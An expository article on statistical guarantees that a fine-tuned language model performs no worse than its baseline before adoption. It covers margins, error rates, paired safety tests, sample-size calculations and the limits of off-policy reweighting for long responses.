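# Guaranteed no-worse-than-baseline updates for fine-tuning language models

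## What a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee says

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ordinary methods return the policy that looks best on the available data. A safe method returns a new policy only when the data show, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that it performs at least as well as the policy already in use, called the baseline. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) had in mind systems that run on many separate devices and are hard to patch quickly, and treatments whose outcome takes years to show. In both cases, a bad update can stay in use for a long time.

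Developers of language models face a similar decision whenever they fine-tune. They have a model in service, train a possible successor (the candidate), and must decide whether to switch. The candidate usually scores higher on whatever the training optimised, but it may still be worse than the current model at what users need.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. We can describe this process in terms of situations and actions in two ways.

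One way is to treat the whole response as a single action. Given a prompt $x$, the model produces response $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the response earns a reward $r(x,y)$, and the episode ends. In reinforcement learning, this one-step problem is called a bandit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the standard setup for training on human feedback, in which prompts come from a fixed dataset, the response doesn't affect the next prompt, and the reward applies to the response as a whole.

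The other way is to treat each token as an action. The situation is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and each choice changes the situation by adding a token. The probability of a full response is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the reward arrives only at the end and is not discounted for arriving late, the two descriptions give every policy the same average score. The token view makes some difficulties easier to see, though. If a candidate makes each token of a particular 500-token response 1% more likely than the baseline does, the whole response becomes about 145 times more likely, so small changes to each token's probability can add up to a very different policy. Long partial responses also rarely occur twice, which is a problem for methods that count how often each situation appears in the data.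 And when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, its output affects what comes next, so the whole exchange can no longer be described as a single action.

### How post-training changes the policy

Post-training is the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The classic recipe, as Lambert sets it out, has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model $\hat r$, learns to predict their choices. It usually does so through the Bradley-Terry formula:

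$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

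Here $P$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model typically taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the new model move further to increase the score. The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted copy of the reference model. The score $\hat r$ is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward $r$ that people care about.

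Lambert reports that fine-tuning recipes have become far more elaborate since OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, with rewards from automatic checks of code and mathematics, and some developers then merge several specialist models into one. A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee takes the same form for all of these recipes, because it can apply to any procedure that turns data into a candidate, however complicated.

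### The guarantee

The performance of a policy is its average true reward over prompts and responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Write $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ for the model in service after the procedure has run. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\, J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \ge J(\pi_0) - \zeta \,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the largest loss of performance that still counts as "no worse". *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls this the "admissible performance loss". With a positive margin, a method can meet the definition without improving anything, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The error level $\delta$ is the largest accepted probability of adopting a candidate that falls short of the baseline by more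 than the margin. A common choice is 0.05.

Because $J$ is an average over $P$, the guarantee applies to one mix of requests. A certificate based on last year's prompts applies to this year's users only if the mix is the same or nearly the same. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) state this assumption for their own method and warn that the guarantee is only approximate when the assumption fails. They add that advertisers often retrain daily for this reason.

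The probability, which is the part people most easily misread, is over the random draw of the data, not over the user's next prompt. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the general form as $\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta$, where $D$ is the data, $a$ is the learning algorithm and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. They specify that $D$ is the only source of randomness. For a language model, $D$ would include the sampled prompts, the sampled responses and the judgments of whichever raters were on shift. The performance of any given model is fixed but unknown. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, make the same point about their setting, choosing whom to treat or target.

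If a thousand teams run the same procedure, each on its own fresh sample of data, then with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most 50 of them end up with a model that is worse than the baseline by more than $\zeta$. The probability describes the procedure across samples and doesn't apply to any one team's finished model, which either is or is not that much worse.

Even when the guarantee holds, far fewer than 95% of adopted models may be good. Suppose that 990 of the thousand teams have candidates just past the margin, and that a test lets each of them through 5% of the time. About 50 bad candidates pass, along with at most 10 good ones, so more than four in five of the adopted models are worse than the ones they replaced. A developer whose training runs mostly produce bad candidates should therefore trust a pass less than $1-\delta$ suggests.

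A Bayesian version of the guarantee does attach a probability to the case at hand. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion of this kind, which holds the data fixed and treats the environment as random, with a distribution that reflects the uncertainty remaining after seeing the data. This requires a prior distribution over environments, which for a language model would have to cover what users want. The version above, which treats the data as random and the environment as fixed, needs no such prior. From here on, "guarantee" refers to that version unless otherwise noted.

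### Four things it is often confused with

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute limit on expected harm, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,y)] \le \alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. For example, a user might allow a model that answers medical questions to make false claims in at most 2% of its answers. If the baseline and the candidate both make false claims in 10% of answers, both exceed the limit, but the candidate still satisfies the relative guarantee because it is no worse than the baseline.

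In the 2015 method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user sets a minimum performance, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below it with probability at most $\delta$. Setting that minimum to the baseline's measured score makes the guarantee relative to the baseline, but as Cho and colleagues point out, the method ignores the error in that score.

Preference data suit the relative form better. Adding the same constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so an absolute threshold on the scores is meaningless until someone fixes the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do. The constant cancels in the difference $J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - J(\pi_0)$.

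Because $J$ is an average, the guarantee does not ensure improvement on every prompt. A candidate can pass if it gets better at programming but worse at questions about medication, or if it serves most users slightly better and a few much worse.

**Improvement in expectation.** A procedure that gains two points in 60% of runs and loses one point in the other 40% has an expected gain of 0.8 points, but its failure rate is higher than any sensible $\delta$ allows. A procedure that keeps the baseline in 96% of runs and severely damages the model in the other 4% has a negative expected gain, yet it satisfies the guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$. This is possible because the formula doesn't limit how bad the failures can be. Cho and colleagues therefore define the error rate and the expected improvement as separate quantities. The conformal risk control that Prinster and colleagues extend bounds an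 expectation, averaged over both the calibration data and the next case, so it contains no $\delta$.

The KL term in the training objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. It is a safety device only in a loose sense, because it limits how far the probabilities move without taking account of which responses become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 0.1% of the time. A candidate that gives the same answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves identically, has a KL divergence of only about 0.014 from the reference on that prompt. Whether this tenfold increase is tolerable depends on the reward, which the divergence doesn't include. In practice, according to Prinster and colleagues, a user who wants to keep risk below some level has to set a divergence budget or a penalty weight instead, and learn by trial and error how that setting maps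 to risk.

### Why the margin matters

Setting $\zeta = 0$ requires the candidate to be no worse than the baseline at all. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would then be rejected about 95% of the time. This is because a method that meets the guarantee must reject any worse candidate at least 95% of the time, however small the difference, and no finite dataset can separate an arbitrarily small difference from none.

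A simple test shows the arithmetic. Score both models on $n$ prompts, take the average difference $\hat\Delta$, and adopt the candidate if the lower confidence bound clears the margin:

$$\hat\Delta - z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \;\ge\; -\zeta$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences and $z_{1-\delta}$ is about 1.64 for $\delta = 0.05$. When the two models are truly equal, the chance of adoption is approximately $\Phi(\zeta\sqrt n / s - z_{1-\delta})$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At $\zeta = 0$ this is just $\delta$, and more data do not help. With scores between 0 and 1, $s = 0.5$, a margin of 0.02 and 10,000 prompts, it rises to about 99%.

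Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. A new drug may be worth having because it has fewer side effects or an easier schedule, even if it works no better than the old one. A trial designed to show superiority is the wrong tool for such a drug. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) describe the alternative, a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment is "not unacceptably worse". They observe that only an infinite sample could show exact equivalence, so investigators choose a margin for how much worse the new treatment may be. Many model updates are similar, in that the developer wants a cheaper model or a fix for one fault and hopes that everything else stays as it was.

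In an example from Schumi and Wittes, a new drug is both non-inferior and inferior to the old one. The margin is 3 points and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to −1.5. The drug is non-inferior because the whole interval lies above −3, and inferior because the whole interval lies below zero. With enough test prompts, a developer could likewise properly certify a model that is measurably worse on the same data. The developer therefore has to fix the margin $\zeta$ before anyone looks at the results. No statistical formula can settle its size, because that depends on how much harm is acceptable.

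Drug trials have a customary method for setting the margin, which Schumi and Wittes describe. Researchers conservatively estimate how much the old treatment beats a placebo, then require the new one to preserve a set fraction of that benefit, such as 50 or 75%. A developer could copy this by measuring how far the baseline beats the model it was trained from. A margin in Bradley-Terry scores can also be read as a preference rate. A uniform loss of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the candidate's response to the baseline's about 47.5% of the time.

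In some methods the margin $\zeta$ is derived rather than chosen. In the main theorem of Laroche and colleagues, $\zeta$ equals an error term minus the candidate's estimated gain. The error term shrinks as the method requires more data before departing from the baseline.

### When no candidate passes

Sometimes there is too little data, or the candidate is too close to the baseline in performance, to certify the candidate. An algorithm that had to return a new model anyway could not keep its error rate below $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues (2015) therefore let the algorithm return "no solution found", in which case the baseline can stay in use. This result means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the candidate is bad. The option is suitable only if keeping the baseline is acceptable, which it may not be when the baseline has a fault that needs urgent repair.

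The guarantee is very easy to satisfy when a procedure is allowed to keep the baseline. A procedure that always keeps it has an error rate of zero. One that ignores the data, keeps the baseline 95% of the time and otherwise installs a model at random has an error rate of at most 5%, so it meets the guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$. A useful method therefore also needs high power, where power is the probability of adopting a candidate that is good enough.

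In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke this constraint, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often made it more common. The "no worse" condition can apply to one chosen harm while the algorithm optimises something else. For a language model, that might mean more helpful answers with no increase in dangerous ones.

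*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also separates the mistake rate, which is how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline, from the improvement rate, which is how often it returns a better one. On synthetic data, the paper's method kept the mistake rate at or below 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions. A simpler method did better with 500 samples or fewer, but the paper's method improved on the baseline most often with 1,000 or more. Cho and colleagues find that the usual weakness of earlier methods is low power, because their tests are so strict that the methods return the baseline too often.

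### Three routes to a certificate

The most direct way to get a guarantee is to run a safety test on the finished candidate, using data that played no part in producing or choosing it. Training can use any method, because the guarantee comes entirely from this test. Thomas and colleagues did this in 2015, using a fifth of the data to search for a candidate and the rest to test it.

Another approach is to restrict what the candidate may change. The algorithm of Laroche and colleagues lets the new policy change the baseline's probability for an action in a given situation only if the data contain enough examples of that action there to judge the change. Otherwise, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability.

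The remaining route is to limit each training step. This works because a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two, a result that Prinster and colleagues trace to Kakade and Langford's 2002 work. If the steps are small enough and the old policy's risk is known, developers can bound the possible damage from each step before deploying the result.

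## Testing a candidate model before adopting it

A safety test works with any training method, and its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Testing for a small improvement can take anywhere from a few hundred prompts to tens of millions of logged responses, depending mainly on whether the candidate can answer the test prompts itself.

### One candidate, one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, takes three inputs: recorded episodes, each labelled with the policy that produced it; a minimum performance; and an error level $\delta$. An episode is one complete run of a policy, which for a language model could be a prompt and its response. In the experiments, the minimum was the measured performance of the initial policy and $\delta$ was 0.05. The algorithm has four steps:

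1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a selection set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate, using only the selection set.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, using only the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the required minimum. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

For each policy it considers, the search in step 2 uses the selection data to predict the lower bound that the test set would give, taking the size of the test set into account. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

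A developer could choose among checkpoints of a language model in the same way. Suppose the test set has 4,000 prompts and the candidate has to beat the baseline outright. A checkpoint with a true gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 0.6 in its per-prompt differences passes about 68% of the time. A checkpoint with a true gain of 1.5 points but a standard deviation of 0.3 passes about 94% of the time, so it may be better to submit.

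When the selection set is small, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent on those few episodes and then fails the test. The 2015 remedy is to search only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one:

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must keep a probability between 20% and 70%. The value of $\alpha$ is chosen by cross-validation within the selection set. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, this method cut the data needed for a safe improvement under the paper's strictest bound from 900 episodes to 400.

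### Why the test data work only once

The lower bound in step 3 is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ for a policy chosen before anyone looks at the test data. If the search instead tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes, it can make an error when either policy passes wrongly. Thomas and colleagues point out that the error rate can therefore be as high as $2\delta$.

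Fine-tuning usually produces many candidates, because each checkpoint and hyperparameter setting counts as one. If 20 candidates were all just worse than the margin allows, and their test errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at $\delta = 0.05$ would be 64%. Errors on shared prompts are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but the developer doesn't know by how much.

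Developers can easily break this rule by accident. A developer who sees a candidate fail, adjusts the training mix and tests the next version on the same prompts has used the test set for selection, and so has one who adds another thousand prompts after a near miss. For this reason, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires the developer to freeze the candidate, the current model, the scoring rule and the stopping rule before drawing any test data. The framework is meant for systems that modify themselves repeatedly, but the same requirement applies to a single update.

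In one experiment, an image classifier went through two rounds of further training. Each round trained three versions with different learning rates, and the best on development data became the candidate. The first candidate gained 11.7 percentage points on the development data. On 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images, it was right where its parent was wrong 3,941 times and wrong where its parent was right 954 times, a gain of 11.9 points, so the procedure adopted it. The second candidate gained 0.4 points on the development data, which could easily have been luck, since the gain was small and the candidate was the best of three versions. On fresh draws, it was right where its parent was wrong 401 times and wrong where its parent was right 405 times, so the procedure kept the parent. The test did not show that the second candidate was worse than its parent, and on a final set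 of 12,804 images it was 0.04 points better.

Developers can test several candidates at once if they lower the error level $\delta$ for each test to compensate. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pairwise comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, this requires about 90% more prompts for the same power. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing only that one often takes fewer prompts.

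### Three ways to compute the bound

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues offered three ways to do step 3. All three assume independent episodes and an environment that doesn't change.

A concentration inequality adds only the assumption that returns have known limits. Its error rate is at most $\delta$ at every sample size, for any distribution within those limits. Because it has to cover the worst case, its lower bound is usually much lower than necessary.

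Student's t-test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large samples, but the sample must be larger when the data are more skewed.

The bootstrap resamples the observed data with replacement many times and uses the spread of the samples' averages to set the bound. The 2015 version draws 2,000 samples and corrects for skew. The bootstrap assumes that the data resemble the population closely enough, including in the tails, where there are few observations. The authors call the algorithm "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two methods.

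They compared the concentration bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on a heavily skewed distribution with a known mean, using samples of 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 trials. The concentration bound was never wrong. The t-test erred less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap stayed close to 5% throughout. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) repeated the comparison with a million trials and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. A bootstrap certificate at $\delta = 0.05$ therefore limits the error rate to only approximately 5%.

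The t-test was cautious here because the long tail was on the high side. When the long tail is on the low side, the t-test makes the more dangerous error of setting the bound too high. Suppose a candidate makes a disastrous mistake on one prompt in 5,000, and the scoring rule counts each such mistake as a thousand ordinary ones. The candidate has an 82% chance of making no disastrous mistakes on a test set of 1,000 prompts. Both the t-test and the bootstrap would then give too high a bound, because neither method can account for losses that aren't in the data.

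The extra assumptions reduce the amount of data the developer needs. On Mountain Car, the concentration bound never allowed a policy change with 50 episodes and needed 900 to produce an improvement. Across the 2015 case studies, the bootstrap allowed improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Observed error rates stayed below 0.6% for all three methods, compared with the permitted 5%.

For ordinary language-model tests, the choice between the t-test and the bootstrap matters less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary when scores have finite variance and there are many questions, because the central limit theorem applies. Whether to accept a normal approximation at all matters more, and it has a large effect on the number of prompts needed.

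### How many prompts a test needs

Let both models answer the same $n$ prompts, with each response scored between 0 and 1, and let $X_i$ be the candidate's score minus the baseline's on prompt $i$. Each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest concentration inequality, gives the lower bound

$$\bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The candidate passes if this is above zero. If the true gain is $\mu$, Wu and colleagues show that the candidate passes with probability at least $1-\beta$ whenever

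$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For a gain of 2 points ($\mu = 0.02$), $\delta = 0.05$ and 80% power ($\beta = 0.2$), the two square roots are 1.73 and 1.27. The square of their sum is about 9, and $2/\mu^2$ is 5,000, so the test needs about 45,000 prompts.

The normal approximation uses the standard deviation $s$ of the differences:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, s^2}{\mu^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.25}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}900$$

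This assumes $s = 0.5$. The Hoeffding figure is nearly 12 times larger. A factor of four comes from the fact that Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for the noisiest possible scores, where every difference is +1 or −1 and the standard deviation is close to 1. The remaining factor of about three comes from the inequality being loose.

The empirical Bernstein inequality is an intermediate option that also doesn't assume normality but uses the variance measured in the data. The table compares all three on the same problem, using a normal approximation for the power of the Bernstein test.

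| True gain | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, $s = 0.5$ | Normal approximation, $s = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 7,200 | 1,900 | 620 |
| 2 points | 45,000 | 9,600 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 180,000 | 35,000 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 720,000 | 133,000 | 62,000 |

With a margin $\zeta$, the chance of certifying a candidate depends on $\mu + \zeta$. So 3,900 prompts also give an 80% chance of certifying that a candidate as good as the baseline is no more than 2 points worse.

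For answers that are either right or wrong, Wu and colleagues' image classifier work used an exact test that avoids both the normal approximation and the slack. The test uses only the prompts that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, it wins each of these prompts with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance that fair coin flips, one per prompt used, would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. The test works only for a margin of zero, because with a positive margin the candidate's chance of winning each prompt also depends on how often the models disagree.

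### What pairing saves

These calculations all use the same prompts for both models. The alternative is to test each model on its own set of prompts, which adds noise because one set may happen to be easier. For two models $A$ and $B$, the variance of the per-prompt difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

and separate prompts remove the last term. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance and so halves the number of prompts. (For exactly this case, Miller gives a saving of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His own formula gives 1/12. The slip carries over to his sample-size example, where 969 questions should be about 730.)

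The standard deviation of 0.5 used above is realistic for a comparison of two fairly different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. This gives a standard deviation of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.3 at 90%, where the number of prompts needed falls from 3,900 to about 1,400.

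A safety test needs far fewer examples when the candidate differs only slightly from its baseline, as it does after the small, targeted updates that developers make most often. In the second round of the image experiment, the two models differed in correctness on only 806 of 25,000 draws, so the paired difference in correctness had a standard deviation of about 0.18. At that level of disagreement, about 500 paired examples would be enough to detect a 2-point gain with 80% power. Without pairing, two models with 77% accuracy would need about 5,500 examples each.

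Some of the remaining noise comes from the models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that the smallest statistically significant difference at 50% accuracy is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

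Averaging several answers per prompt helps only if scoring more answers doesn't mean using fewer prompts, as when a computer scores code by running it. If a developer can afford only a fixed number of human labels and takes $K$ answers from each model per prompt, the number of prompts is inversely proportional to $K$. The variance of the result is then proportional to $K\omega^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\omega^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between answers to the same prompt. This is smallest at $K = 1$, so the developer should label one answer from each model per prompt and use as many prompts as the labels allow.

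Wang shows that in one comparison of two training runs, averaging across five consecutive checkpoints raised the test statistic from 1.7 to 3.5. The higher statistic is good evidence about which run is better, but it doesn't certify the one checkpoint that the developer will deploy.

The most common mistake in computing error bars is treating related prompts as independent. Ten questions about the same passage, or one question in ten languages, carry less information than ten unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the test is about as precise as 1,000 independent questions. Treating each group of related prompts as a unit when computing the variance corrects this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so by resampling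 whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

The same paper cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors underestimated by that much, a safety test with a stated $\delta$ of 5% would pass a candidate just beyond the margin 16 to 26% of the time. A developer can check for this by running the whole procedure, with a margin of zero, on two samples from the same model. Since the true difference is zero, the test should pass the second sample about 5% of the time.

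### Evaluating a candidate from old responses

High Confidence Policy Improvement was designed for settings where nobody can run the candidate before approving it. A new policy for dosing a drug or targeting advertisements might do harm during testing. The algorithm therefore uses off-policy evaluation, which estimates the candidate's performance from episodes that earlier policies produced.

The method is to reweight the old data. If the baseline $\pi_0$ produced the responses and $\pi_c$ is the candidate, then

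$$J(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_c(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_0}\big[w(x,y)\, r(x,y)\big]$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. A response that the candidate would give ten times as often as the baseline has a weight of ten, and the average of $w\,r$ over the log is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance. In an episode with several actions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each action. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the estimate doesn't require them.

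The estimate is unbiased only if the baseline gives some probability to every response the candidate might produce. Otherwise the log can never contain some of the candidate's responses, and if rewards are zero or more, the estimate is too low on average. A lower bound is still valid in that case, but the candidate is less likely to pass the test. Language models often fail to meet this condition on the baseline because many systems sample only from the more likely tokens, which gives the rest a probability of exactly zero.

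The larger problem is variance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured it on a simplified Mountain Car with 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes. The average weighted return was 0.191. At any one step, the candidate was at most about three times as likely as the old policy to take a given action. Over 20 steps, a factor of three compounds to billions, so a single weighted return could in principle have been that large. The largest in the data was about 316. The authors computed 95% lower bounds from these data in four ways:

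| Inequality | What the bound depends on | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | Average and largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Average, measured variance and largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | All observed values, including the largest | 0.055 |
| New bound (2015) | Average and variance after capping large values | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid, but the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are negative, so they give no information in a problem where returns cannot be negative. Both contain a term proportional to the largest possible value, which is in the billions, and 100,000 episodes are far too few to offset it. Anderson's inequality avoids this term but requires all the episodes to come from the same policy.

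The new bound replaces every weighted return above a cap with the cap itself. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The range problem returns if the cap is too high, and much of the candidate's estimated performance is discarded if it is too low. The best value here was around 100. The cap must not depend on the data that produce the bound, so one twentieth of the episodes were set aside to choose it.

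### Why long responses defeat reweighting

Twenty steps is very short for text. The weight for a response of several hundred tokens is a product of several hundred ratios, and *VESPO* (2026), which deals with the same weights in training, notes that their variance grows exponentially with length.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the logarithm of the weight, over responses from the baseline, is normally distributed with variance $v$. Importance weights always average 1 when the baseline covers the candidate's responses, and this forces the mean of the logarithm to be $-v/2$. The KL divergence between the two models is then $v/2$ in either direction, and the mean squared weight is

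$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{v} = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If the KL divergence over a whole response is 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the mean squared weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is also roughly how many logged responses are needed to provide as much information as one fresh response from the candidate. Replacing 3,900 fresh responses would take about 86 million logged ones, all with trustworthy labels. A change of 5 nats is not unusually large, since a 500-token response reaches it with an average of 0.01 nats per token.

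Real log-weights need not be normal, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously. The difficulty arises because, under the normal assumption, half of the candidate's responses fall in a region that the baseline reaches only about once in 1,300 tries. A log of 1,000 baseline responses has a 46% chance of containing none from that region, and no weighting of the logged responses can make up for the missing ones.

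The usual diagnostic can miss this. The effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of responses when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single response dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses it to detect when a few responses dominate a training update. But the formula includes only the weights that are in the log. If the log contains none of the responses that would have had very large weights, the effective sample size can look healthy.

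Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. They expected smoothing the weights to make reweighting usable. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the log to above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of the pairs correctly. The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people, so both figures measure agreement with another model, but reweighting still did far worse against the same labels.

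They attribute this to poor coverage. For models that differed meaningfully from the one that produced the log, only 19 to 49% of logged responses fell in the region containing 90% of the new model's own responses. They advise against relying on logs when this share is below 70%, and only near-copies of the logging model met that standard. Even an exact copy, whose weights should all have been 1, had an effective sample size of only 26% instead of 100%, because the probabilities computed afterwards did not match those at the time of generation.

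Most of the techniques used to control the weights in training don't work for certificates. *VESPO* describes one popular method that replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. This keeps the weights small, but the average of the reweighted scores no longer estimates the candidate's performance. Clipping the ratios, which is common in training, also introduces bias. The 2015 cap is an exception, and it is safe because its bias always lowers the bound.

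*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) doesn't use the models' probabilities, so it also works when an interface hides them. It starts with an automatic judge's scores for the new model's responses, then corrects them using human labels on the old model's responses. It converts all responses to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and gives more weight to old responses that are close to new ones. The label on an old response can therefore help correct the score of a new one that has a similar meaning but different wording, even if the new model would almost never produce the old wording. In the paper's tests, the method had smaller errors than the alternatives.

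The estimate has two weaknesses as a basis for a certificate. First, its guarantee is weaker than a lower bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ for a given amount of data. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right value if either the judge or the reweighting does. Second, closeness in meaning is a poor guide when a small detail decides the score. Two answers about a medicine may have nearly the same embedding but give doses that differ by a factor of ten.

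### When the candidate can simply answer

For most text-only models, a developer can avoid reweighting. Standard off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can run the new policy, but Landesberg and Narayan point out that generating text with a language model is cheap compared with getting trustworthy grades for it. The candidate can answer stored prompts on the developer's own machines, where only the graders see bad answers. Each answer then counts fully, so the developer can go back to the paired test with its 3,900 prompts.

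Labels then become the scarce resource. Scoring both models' answers to 3,900 prompts takes 7,800 labels, and the graders must be experts if the prompts concern medicine or law. A learned judge can reduce the number of human labels, provided that its errors are understood. The developer can also save labels by choosing one candidate on separate data, then keeping it close enough to the baseline for pairing to help, and then setting a margin that reflects the harm at stake. The power calculation should come first, because if the budget allows only 500 labelled pairs and the models differ as much as Wang's rule suggests, the test will usually return "no solution found" even when the candidate is really 2 points better.

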